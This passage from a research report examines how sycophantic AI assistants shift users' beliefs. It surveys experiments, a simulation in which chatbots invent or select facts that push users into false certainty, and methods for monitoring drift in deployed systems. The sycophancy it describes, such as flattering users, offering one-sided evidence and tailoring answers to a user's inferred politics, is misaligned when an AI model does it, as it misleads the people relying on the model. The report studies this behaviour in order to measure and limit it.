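| Imagined dispute, replies varied in warmth | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, replies labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between the affirmed group and the other group. Neither a warmer tone nor a label saying a person wrote the reply had a significant effect on these outcomes. One-sidedness may again be part of the mechanism, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in the preprint of the same paper that the affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

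These are some of the largest effects in the literature on AI and beliefs, but they are differences between groups that received opposite kinds of reply. In the imagined disputes, the AI told one group that they were right and the other that they were wrong. A gap of two points could mean that affirmation raised people's confidence by two points, that criticism lowered it by two, or some combination of the two. The experiments had no group that made up its mind without AI, so we can't tell which.

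### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison and a much longer exposure in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks, each at least seven turns long. The researchers picked topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

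All three versions ran on GPT-4o. Models tend to agree with users even when not instructed to, so the researchers made the neutral version by using a second model call to remove validating language from the first reply. This is a practical way to define neutrality, at least for tone.

| Outcome, sycophantic compared with neutral AI | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | yes |
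| Inclination to ask the AI rather than close others for advice | +0.19 | yes |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | no |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | no |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | no |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | no |

People in the sycophantic group were also no more certain of their perspectives than people in the neutral group, though they were more certain than people in the challenging group. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did.

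After three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found changes in how people felt about their relationships and where they would turn for advice, but not in how sure or how humble they were. The humility result is fairly good evidence against a large effect, but with about 340 people per group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. The social satisfaction finding also deserves some caution because the researchers preregistered that measure only as exploratory.

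The effects of the sycophantic AI didn't seem to build up much. Participants felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks passed, but their certainty after each session stayed flat or declined a little, and the shift in where they would seek advice appeared early and then persisted. The trial may have been a weak test of accumulation, though. Participants chose from 16 topics, so nobody revisited the same belief 12 times, and the researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, so the assistant couldn't adapt to them over time.

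The shift towards asking the AI matters for later drift even though no belief had moved. In another of the experiments, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked things through enough (0.26 SD). If they then skip that conversation, they miss any objection the other person would have raised. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether this happens.

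### Thirty decisions that went the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a sycophantic AI pulled people away from their initial leanings. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a list of 30 that economists had assembled for an earlier study. The decisions included how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, what a taxpayer owed, and how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. For each decision, participants first said which way they leaned. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to talk to a chatbot with an ordinary friendly prompt for about three minutes, or to talk to one with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

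The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Even so, people who had leaned towards a higher answer chose answers 0.113 SD lower than similar people who decided alone, and people who had leaned towards a lower answer chose answers 0.103 SD higher. The gap between the two groups was 1.03 SD among people who decided alone, and 0.22 SD smaller among those who used the chatbot. The outward push was therefore about −0.11 SD per person, and the slant was close to zero.

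Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would move people's beliefs further apart. It did so in at most one task, the one about the price of coffee, where the result was only marginally significant.

With the extra instruction, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the pull towards the middle disappeared. The remaining change in the gap, −0.03 SD, was not significant. Sycophancy therefore did affect users, leaving the two groups 0.18 SD further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but this only cancelled the moderating effect of having a conversation.

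Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people tend to overlook considerations against their own leaning, so the few that the chatbot mentions carry more weight. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 SD, which random noise or extra thinking time would not easily explain. By a crude calculation, when 62% of considerations support the user and 38% oppose her, the two sides balance if an opposing consideration counts 1.6 times as much as a supporting one. At 77% and 23%, it has to count 3.4 times as much. Since the more agreeable chatbot had almost no net effect, the true ratio in these tasks may have been near 3.4.

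If that is right, the result may not last through repeated use. By the fifth conversation about the same decision, the opposing points the user had overlooked are no longer new to her, but the assistant can keep affirming her. The experiment can't test this because each participant considered each decision only once.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

Much of the apparent disagreement among these studies disappears when they are grouped by what each one compared the sycophantic AI with.

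| Comparison | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming against critical AI | Cheng, Lee and colleagues | 1 to 2 points more "in the right", out of 7 |
| Affirming against challenging AI | Rathje and colleagues | About 5 points more extreme |
| Affirming against neutral AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | No significant change in certainty or humility |
| Extra-agreeable against ordinary AI | Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap 0.18 SD wider |
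| Affirming AI against a chat about pets | Rathje and colleagues | 2.68 points more extreme |
| Extra-agreeable AI against no AI | Conlon and Schwardmann | No significant change |
| Ordinary AI against a chat about pets | Rathje and colleagues | No significant rise in extremity |
| Ordinary AI against no AI | Conlon and Schwardmann | Gap 0.22 SD narrower |

When researchers compare an agreeable AI with one that pushes back, the difference in users' beliefs is large, but it combines the effects of agreement and criticism. Comparing the agreeable AI with a neutral one isolates the effect of agreement, which is small or absent. If researchers instead compare it with no AI, the difference also includes the effect of whatever users learned from the conversation, which can be larger than the effect of agreement.

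The default assistant is also an awkward baseline because it is already sycophantic. In Naveed and Fain's tests, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark where 50% would be neutral. Opinions changed in around 37% of discussions, with little difference among the four versions tested. But people moved further from the neutral point in 28% of discussions with the default version and 26% with the most sycophantic one, compared with 19% with the objective version. The paper reports these last figures only as description, and 50 people per version is too few for firm conclusions. Still, the figures suggest that a developer could compare a more sycophantic release with its current one, find no difference, and miss that both move people further from neutral.

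Two results still conflict. Rathje and colleagues' affirming chatbot made people more extreme than a control group that never discussed the issue, but Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-agreeable chatbot did not. I suspect the topics explain the difference. Most people have heard the case against their own view of gun control many times, so a chatbot can raise few points they haven't considered, whereas hardly anyone has thought through the arguments about how many counting tasks to do for 25 cents each. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity or ego is at stake. An evaluator could test this by using the same chatbots on both kinds of topic in one experiment.

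The studies agree more about the mechanism. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of the effect on choices and flattery was the worst, which matches Rathje and colleagues' result about one-sided facts. Coders who read logs for sycophancy should therefore record what a reply includes and leaves out before they count compliments.

### Agreement that grows with memory

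All of these experiments held the assistant's behaviour fixed, but a real assistant accumulates information about its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that makes it more agreeable. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked the study's chatbot about 90 of their ordinary questions. The researchers then asked five models for advice on disputes from the same Reddit forum, with and without a student's history attached. Another model judged whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

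Attaching a short profile of the student, like those that commercial memory features generate, raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations attached, but not with the profile. It also became 15% more agreeable with an invented conversation unrelated to the student, so some of the increase may come from the longer context rather than from information about the user.

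Jain and colleagues also looked at whether models' explanations of political topics took on the user's viewpoint. The explanations did so only when the model could infer that viewpoint, which GPT 4.1 Mini did at least roughly for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Something similar can happen within a single conversation. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had AI-driven characters with different politics talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Both systems consistently adapted their answers to the characters' ideology, even though the characters never stated it.

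If memory makes replies more agreeable over time, the weekly push in the carry-over model grows with use. Suppose the push starts at 0.01 SD a week with a retention of 0.98, so drift would level off at 0.50 SD. If memory makes replies 45% more agreeable and the push rises in proportion, drift would level off at 0.73 SD instead. The proportional rise is a guess, since Jain and colleagues measured only replies, not beliefs. But the example shows why testing a release on fresh accounts can understate its effect. The evaluator should put the same fixed questions to accounts that are a day, a month and a year old, with memory on and off, and count the supporting and opposing considerations in each reply.

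### How a rational user can spiral

News reports have described users who became convinced, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented nearly 300 such cases. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether this happens only to users who reason badly. They simulate a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

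The user starts out 50% confident in each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, and the more she believes an answer, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then draws two facts about the world. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The user assumes that it always reports one of the two facts at random.

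Each reply multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 in one direction or the other. Twelve more replies for the falsehood than for the truth are therefore enough to take her from 50% to over 99% confidence in something false. If q is her current confidence in the falsehood, then

chance that the next reply supports the falsehood = π × q + (1 − π) × 0.4

This chance passes one half when q is above 0.4 + 0.1 ÷ π. Beyond that point, her confidence in the error grows on average, so she becomes more likely to state it and the chatbot then gives it more support. A similar calculation works for a chatbot that never invents anything and only chooses which of the two true facts to report.

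| Share of sycophantic replies (π) | Tipping point if the chatbot may invent facts | Tipping point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | none |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that real models give sycophantic replies 50% to 70% of the time. Restricting a chatbot to the truth makes it much harder for it to convince a user of a falsehood, but at that rate of sycophancy it still can, because in 64% of rounds at least one of the two true facts supports the falsehood.

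The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, π. With no sycophancy, hardly any users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. That share rose with π, to about half at π = 1. The other half became convinced of the truth, so the average belief stayed near 50% while individual users grew certain. The average was also flat in the earlier case of two camps, but here the camps formed during the conversations. An evaluator watching for spirals therefore has to count the users who end up at the extremes.

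When users believed the chatbot was impartial, random false replies caused fewer spirals than sycophantic ones, which supports the idea that the feedback causes many of the spirals. In another version of the model, the user was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, she could usually tell that the chatbot was sycophantic. For this user, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

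I don't think the ideal user modelled by Chandra and colleagues is an upper limit on how well real people can resist, as they claim. That user hears about the question only from the chatbot, never forgets, and treats every reply as fresh evidence. A real user who half listens, or who mentions her theory to a sceptical brother, reasons less perfectly but may be safer. The model shows that spirals don't require irrationality, but its settings are too arbitrary to estimate how common spirals are.

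Batista and Griffiths also analyse how a rational person would respond to a sycophantic AI. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this work as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias in a puzzle from 1960. In the puzzle, people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers and mostly test examples that fit their first guess.

The models and the 30-decision experiment imply opposite movements in early conversations. In Chandra and colleagues' model, every fact has the same weight, so a user with a strong enough leaning starts moving outward at once. In the experiment, opposing considerations seemed to count for more, and people moved inward. Both patterns could occur at different times if opposing considerations lose their force once the user has heard them. An evaluator could test this by having people discuss the same question every week for two months with an ordinary assistant that has its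 memory switched on, while a control group discusses something else. If the considerations do lose their force, people should move inward after the first conversation and outward later.

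## Monitoring a deployed system

A trial follows a few thousand people for a few weeks, and by the time it ends the developer has often released a newer model. Between trials, the developer can look for drift in the beliefs of its ordinary users, who are far more numerous and keep using the product after a trial would have ended. Web companies have tracked users this way for years, mostly to learn the long-run effects of advertisements. Their study designs also work for assistants, with some changes.

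### Users who never get the update

A *holdout group* is a random set of users whom a company keeps on an older or plainer version for comparison with everyone else. Facebook has had one since 2013. It randomly assigns 0.5% of new users to see almost no advertisements, and they don't know they are in the group. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 13,449 people from the holdout and 39,717 who saw advertisements as usual, and offered each person money to give up Facebook for a month. The median amount people would accept was $31.95 in the holdout and $31.04 among the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

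If the survey had asked about a belief instead, groups of that size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.028 SD, slightly smaller than the effect Kalla measured after eight weeks. The developer of an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users could detect an even smaller difference. Half a percent of those users is 6 million people, and if 1% of them answered a survey, along with an equal number of ordinary users, the developer could detect a difference of 0.016 SD.

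A permanent group also reveals effects that build up slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on Pandora, a music service, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to audio advertisements as a one-month test would have suggested.

Facebook's holdout is easy to run because the company only has to leave something out. An AI developer has to keep an old model running for its holdout group, whose members will notice that the model is falling behind newer ones. Some will move to a rival, so the developer should survey everyone it originally assigned, including those who left, as in a trial. It should also track the holdout group's share of active accounts. If the group made up 0.50% of new accounts but makes up 0.45% of active ones a year later, its members are leaving faster than other users.

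Giving the holdout the current model without one feature, such as memory, may be cheaper, but the comparison then measures only that feature's effect. In either design, as in a trial, the comparison does not measure any slant that both versions share.

People in the holdout also read emails, posts and articles that other people wrote with the new version. If that version lowers its users' trust in others by 0.10 SD, and this indirect exposure lowers the holdout's trust by 0.03 SD, the measured difference will be only 0.07 SD. Surveying more people doesn't fix this, because the holdout is still exposed.

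### How Google measured a learned habit

The best precedent for measuring a slow change in users is *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). Google's search advertising group studied whether some advertisements teach people to ignore the rest, which they call *ads blindness*. They couldn't measure this by comparing the clicks of people who saw more advertisements with those of people who saw fewer, because the two groups were looking at different pages and would click differently even if nobody had learned anything. That immediate difference also varied with the season and with other updates, often by more than the slow effect, and the group found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistical models.

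It changed the design of the experiment instead:

1. Both groups get the same version, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group gets the changed version, typically for about three months.
3. Both groups get the same version again. Any difference that remains must come from what users learned in the second step.

The drawback is having to wait months for any result, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it picked a new random set of browsers from the pool on the old version and gave them the changed version for that day only. It compared them with browsers that had been on the changed version all along. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day, so the difference between them measured how much the long-exposed users had learned so far.

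Hohnhold and colleagues plotted this difference for ten changes to the advertising system. People's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off, with roughly the same learning rate in all ten cases. The carry-over model predicts the same shape for beliefs. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short tests could have suggested that showing more advertisements would raise revenue.

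The measurements seem trustworthy. The researchers ran comparisons that should have shown no effect, checked that larger changes had larger effects, and found that the quality of the advertisements predicted which way users' behavior would change. But a click is easier to record than a belief, and Google tracked browsers rather than people. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) say in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the method can also measure what users learn outside advertising.

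An assistant's logs have the same problem as Google's clicks. Users of a release that encourages suspicion may write more suspicious messages either because they have become suspicious or because the assistant keeps raising the subject. Once both groups have the same version, any remaining difference in their opening questions comes from the users. However, if memory is on, the assistant may behave differently for long-exposed users because it still has notes from the earlier release. The evaluator should turn memory off during the comparison.

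The third step also measures retention after months of small nudges rather than after one strong conversation. If the earlier release had moved its users by 0.10 SD over six months, a steady weekly retention of 0.81 would leave 0.02 SD eight weeks after the switch. The two-speed decay fitted earlier would leave 0.07 SD, because the part that fades quickly makes up little of a drift built up over six months. About 5,800 people in each group would be enough to distinguish these two outcomes.

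### Releasing a version in stages

Developers often release a new version to a few users first and to everyone else later. If they choose at random who gets it when, the rollout becomes an experiment. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), writing about Microsoft's experiments in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe the smallest version, with two periods and three groups. One group never gets the change, another has it in both periods, and the last gets it only in the second. Then

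learned effect = second-period average of the group that had it throughout − second-period average of the group that had just received it

With more groups, the evaluator can see the whole course of the drift in a single survey. The table shows the results expected from a survey in week 24 if the developer had released a version in four stages, eight weeks apart, and that version shifted users' beliefs by 0.01 SD a week.

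| Weeks with the new version | Drift if weekly retention is 0.80 | Drift if weekly retention is 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.042 SD | 0.075 SD |
| 16 | 0.049 SD | 0.138 SD |
| 24 | 0.050 SD | 0.192 SD |

The first and last groups to receive the version differ by 0.05 SD in one column and by 0.19 SD in the other. About 1,300 people per group would be enough to tell the columns apart, even if only the 8-week and 24-week groups were compared. Everyone answers in the same week, so the same news has reached all four groups.

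Microsoft's researchers prefer a simpler method for routine use. They keep two groups and check whether the gap between them is wider late in the experiment than early on. This method needs no staged rollout and detects smaller changes, but it compares gaps from different weeks. If the new version handles election questions differently, the gap may widen in election week even though users have learned nothing. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large errors of this kind rare in their own experiments. Such errors would probably be more common in measurements of political beliefs, because the news changes what people ask about.

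Once a developer has released a version to everybody, comparing people who have used it on fifty days with people who have used it on five can be misleading. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that users with the most days of exposure are likely to be the most engaged. Those users may have trusted other people less to begin with, or may respond differently to the same answers. Choosing starting dates at random removes the first problem. To address the second, the evaluator can group users by how much they used the assistant before the release, and compare early and late starters within each group.

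Staging a release by region would also reduce the contamination that affects a holdout, since most of the people a user talks to would have the same version. But it would require a larger survey, because people in the same region resemble each other. If differences between regions account for 1% of the variation in trust, surveying 2,000 people in one region gives about as much information as surveying 95 people chosen at random nationwide. Surveying 80,000 people across forty regions would be equivalent to surveying about 3,800 chosen that way.

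### Adding up the weeks

With a holdout and a weekly survey, the developer gets a new estimate of drift every week. Testing each estimate separately would miss a slow change, for the same reason that testing each answer does. Engineers who monitor production lines have used a better method since the statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Bourazas (2026) explains the *cumulative sum chart* in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures. Applied to trust, it works like this:

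1. Each week, measure how far users' average trust has fallen below the holdout's, and divide by the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.
2. Subtract a fixed allowance, so that the total tends to shrink when nothing is wrong.
3. Add the result to last week's total.
4. If the new total is below zero, set it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm if the total is above a fixed limit.

In symbols, with z for the week's result in standard errors and k for the allowance,

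total this week = max(0, total last week + z − k)

The best allowance, k, is half the size of the shift the evaluator most wants to catch. For a shift of half a standard error, k is 0.25, and a limit of 5.60 then gives one false alarm every 200 weeks on average.

Suppose a release lowers trust by another 0.004 SD every week. The developer surveys 1,250 new people from each group each week, so each week's estimate has a standard error of 0.04 SD, ten times the weekly drop. The results below are invented but have about as much noise as real surveys of this size would.

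| Week | Measured fall (standard errors) | After subtracting 0.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −0.35 | 1.65 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 1.55 | 3.85 |
| 9 | −0.4 | −0.65 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.55 | 4.75 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 5.90 (alarm) |

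No single week reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in three of the last nine weeks trust appeared unchanged or slightly higher. The chart still raises an alarm in week 11, when the true fall in trust is 0.044 SD.

A weekly test for a fall of more than 1.96 standard errors would give a false alarm about once every 40 weeks. To match the chart's rate of one every 200 weeks, the test would need a threshold of about 2.58 standard errors. If the gap stayed at half a standard error, the test with that higher threshold would take 53 weeks on average to raise an alarm, and the chart would take about 19.

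The week after the last zero is an estimate of when the change began. Here the estimate is week 4, but the fall began in week 1. In Bourazas's worked example, the estimate is three weeks too early. With errors this large, a developer that ships something every two weeks could easily blame the wrong release.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how many charts the developer runs. Watching for rises as well as falls halves the time between false alarms, to 100 weeks. Doing this for 20 beliefs would produce a false alarm about every five weeks. Raising the limit to 8.59 would increase the interval to about 25 weeks, but the charts would take longer to detect real drifts.

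These rates assume that errors in different weeks are independent. Surveying the same people every week breaks that assumption, because an unusually trusting sample stays unusually trusting. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive results, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38. The developer should therefore survey different people each week. It can still survey each person once beforehand, which would reduce the 1,250 to about 450 if earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

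News can trigger false alarms in a chart without a holdout. If a banking scandal lowers everybody's trust by 0.05 SD, a chart of users alone will show this as drift, but the gap between those users and a holdout kept on the old model will barely change. A holdout doesn't help if the old model has no information about the scandal and the new one discusses it at length.

The chart is also designed to tolerate small drifts. A permanent gap of 0.01 SD equals the allowance in this example, so it neither raises nor lowers the total. Restarting the chart after an alarm, with the current gap treated as normal, would bring back the moving baseline that let ten releases through without a flag.

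The developer also needs a second chart for the outward push from sycophancy, which a chart of the average can miss.

### Surveys, chats and time spent

Every method so far needs a measure of belief. Asking people carries a small risk, because a question about trust may make someone think about trust and then raise it with the assistant. Surveying each person only once or twice limits this risk. The developer can also randomly leave some people out of the first survey and check whether they answer the later one differently from those who took both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided a related problem by never mentioning advertisements in their question about the value of Facebook.

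An evaluator can also estimate beliefs from chat logs, which already exist and don't require anyone to answer a survey. These estimates are noisy because people paste in other people's emails, write speeches for characters in novels, and ask for the best case against their own view. Suppose a score based on users' messages correlates at 0.3 with their survey answers. If a release affects the messages only through users' beliefs, a drift of 0.05 SD in beliefs will appear as 0.015 SD in the score, and detecting it will take 11 times as many people as a survey would. A developer has enough users for that. The larger problem is that a new release can change how people write without changing what they believe, so the evaluator should survey some of the users in each group and recheck the link between messages and beliefs after every release.

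Time spent is an even poorer substitute. Facebook users who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on the site than the holdout group, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued it. Early clicks can mislead too. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a change to Microsoft's news page that replaced a button linking to Outlook.com with one linking to a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, apparently because people kept pressing it to try to reach the old site, and clicks on the button beside it rose by 27%. The difference in clicks shrank from day to day, and Microsoft stopped the experiment early.

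### The assistant can drift as well

An assistant's behavior can change even within one conversation, although this report has so far treated it as fixed until the developer replaces the assistant. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the question again. They define a model's beliefs as the positions it states and the actions it takes, and note that these may not match whatever the model represents internally. This hardly matters for measuring influence on users, who only see what the assistant says and does.

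In one task, a model debated moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests with another model that took the opposite side. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Deliberate persuasion raised GPT-5's figure to 72.7%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary chats, because the researchers chose questions on which models tend to disagree, and few users argue as persistently as another model.

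The reading task is closer to everyday use. Models read up to 80,000 words on political and historical figures and their ideas, then answered 51 political questions again. Grok 4 switched sides on 27.2% of them and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When the models looked for material on the web themselves, the figures fell to 10.8% and 1.7%. Reading more of the conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. The models' actions also shifted. For example, a model asked whether it supports a ban on single-use plastics might later have to choose cutlery for an order. In the persuasion task, stated positions changed early in the conversation, but actions kept changing as it went on.

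The tested models are from 2025, so a developer would have to repeat the test on its current model. The test is cheap because it needs no human participants. Each week, the developer can ask the live assistant a fixed set of questions in an empty conversation, after one of typical length, and after a very long one. It should ask each question several times, because some answers change by chance, and record the direction of each change. Geng and colleagues score any movement away from the model's first position as positive. This is a sensible way to measure instability, but it can't show whether a model has become more conservative or more progressive.

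The developer can use these results to interpret an alarm on the chart of users' beliefs. If trust is falling and the assistant's answers have become gloomier only in long conversations, a release test in empty conversations would have missed this change, and the developer should look at how the model handles long histories. If the answers haven't changed, users may be asking different questions, or the drift in their beliefs may come from elsewhere. Changes in users' beliefs and in the assistant's answers can also reinforce each other, since a user's gloomy messages become part of the text that shifts the assistant.

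### What outsiders can see

A developer could let outsiders check much of this without showing them any conversations. The chart of average trust needs six numbers a week: the number of respondents, their average and their spread for each of the two groups. The share of each group at either end of the scale would help reveal users whose certainty keeps growing. Google's measurements of ads blindness were also averages over whole populations. But averages can't link a person's change in belief to the number of nudges they received, or show whether the same people's beliefs changed every month. Very small groups also need privacy protection, because the average for five teenagers in one town reveals something about each of them.

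Outsiders depend on the developer for anything more detailed. Donated chat histories show what some people read, but only the developer knows which version each user had, when the model's instructions changed, and what its own tests found. The think tank CFG complains that social media companies have defended themselves in court by citing inconclusive research while withholding the data that could settle the question. It wants AI rules to require access for independent researchers from the start.

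The European Union has gone furthest towards this. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks", which include effects on elections and mental well-being. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and show that they can protect the data. A national regulator then decides whether to formally request the data from the company. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Bulgarian regulator CRC.

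Those rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), give examples of data researchers can request, including individual histories of what users saw and how they responded, data used to personalise recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems, and results of A/B tests on new features. These data would cover a large part of an exposure inventory and every staged release. Commercial objections don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can lead to stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work inside a secure system from which they can't copy the data. Political opinions count as sensitive personal data under EU law, so a study of political drift needs a specific legal basis.

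The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, so the additional duties under these rules will apply to it by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't cover a smaller companion app, however strongly it affects its users.

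It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Euronews reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that many chats involve no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question is unsettled. It is crucial for drift, because conversations about personal matters, such as a quarrel with a sister, rarely need a web search.

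Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using vetted access under the law to study whether a related product, Google's AI summaries, takes readers away from news sites. Companies may still interpret their duties narrowly. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines "data", which lets platforms offer aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. These might be enough for a cumulative sum chart, but not for counting the nudges each user received.

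The law also can't require a company to run an experiment. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if the data don't exist, and a developer that never kept a holdout group has no results from one to provide.

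## Deciding how much drift is too much, and who answers for it

A trial or monitoring chart gives an evaluator an estimate of drift and a margin of error. Somebody then has to decide whether the product can stay as it is. That decision requires a suitable statistical test, a tolerance (the largest drift judged acceptable) and, when several companies influence the same user, a way to divide the tolerance among them.

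### Why "not significant" is not a pass

Suppose a developer compares 100 users of its assistant with 100 users of a neutral one. If the assistant causes a drift of 0.10 SD, the developer will find no statistically significant difference about 89% of the time. The usual significance test only checks whether the data rule out zero drift, and a small, noisy trial can't rule out much. A developer that treats "not significant" as a pass is therefore more likely to pass if it runs a smaller or noisier trial.

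An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator sets the tolerance before the trial, then checks whether the data rule out any larger drift. Psychologists became interested in these tests when they tried to repeat findings they suspected were false, such as Daryl Bem's 2011 experiments on whether people can see the future. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that they needed a way to show that an effect was too small to matter.

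The common version consists of two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of 0.05 SD in either direction, one test checks whether the data rule out a drift of +0.05 or more, and the other checks −0.05 or less. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both is the same as having the whole 90% interval inside the tolerance:

90% interval = estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

| Estimated drift (SD) | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict at a tolerance of 0.05 |
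|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.067 | no | undecided |
| 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.021 to 0.047 | yes | within |
| 0.004 | 0.020 | −0.029 to 0.037 | no | within |
| 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.062 to 0.128 | yes | above |

The first system's drift is not statistically significant, because its 95% interval, from −0.005 to 0.073, includes zero. But the drift could easily be 0.06, so the system doesn't pass. The second system has the same estimated drift but passes, because its larger trial rules out anything above 0.047. Its drift is still real, and the evaluator should report that along with the pass.

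The last row goes beyond a plain equivalence test, which can only pass a system or fail to pass it. In a tutorial on *three-sided testing*, Isager recommends testing at the same time whether an effect is below, within or above the range of interest, and notes that this doesn't worsen error rates or reduce statistical power. If the result is undecided, someone must then decide who bears the uncertainty. It seems reasonable to hold back a new feature until a larger trial settles the question, and to give an existing product a deadline.

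If the true drift is zero, the evaluator needs about 17.1 ÷ tolerance² people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. For a tolerance of 0.05 SD, that is about 6,900 per group, or 2,500 with a baseline survey. If the true drift is 0.034 SD, the evaluator needs about 48,000 per group, or 17,000 with a baseline survey, because 0.034 is harder to distinguish from 0.05. Kalla's eight-week stealth trial would not pass at this tolerance, because its 90% interval, about −0.009 to 0.077, extends above 0.05.

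### Choosing the number

The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* covers several ways to choose the smallest effect worth caring about. For beliefs, the choice also depends on how people may reasonably influence each other's minds, which no calculation can settle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* offer a starting point. For judging whether manipulation has caused "significant harm", they list how severe the harm is, whether effects accumulate, how many people it reaches, how vulnerable those people are, and whether it lasts. An evaluator of drift should also consider accuracy and consent.

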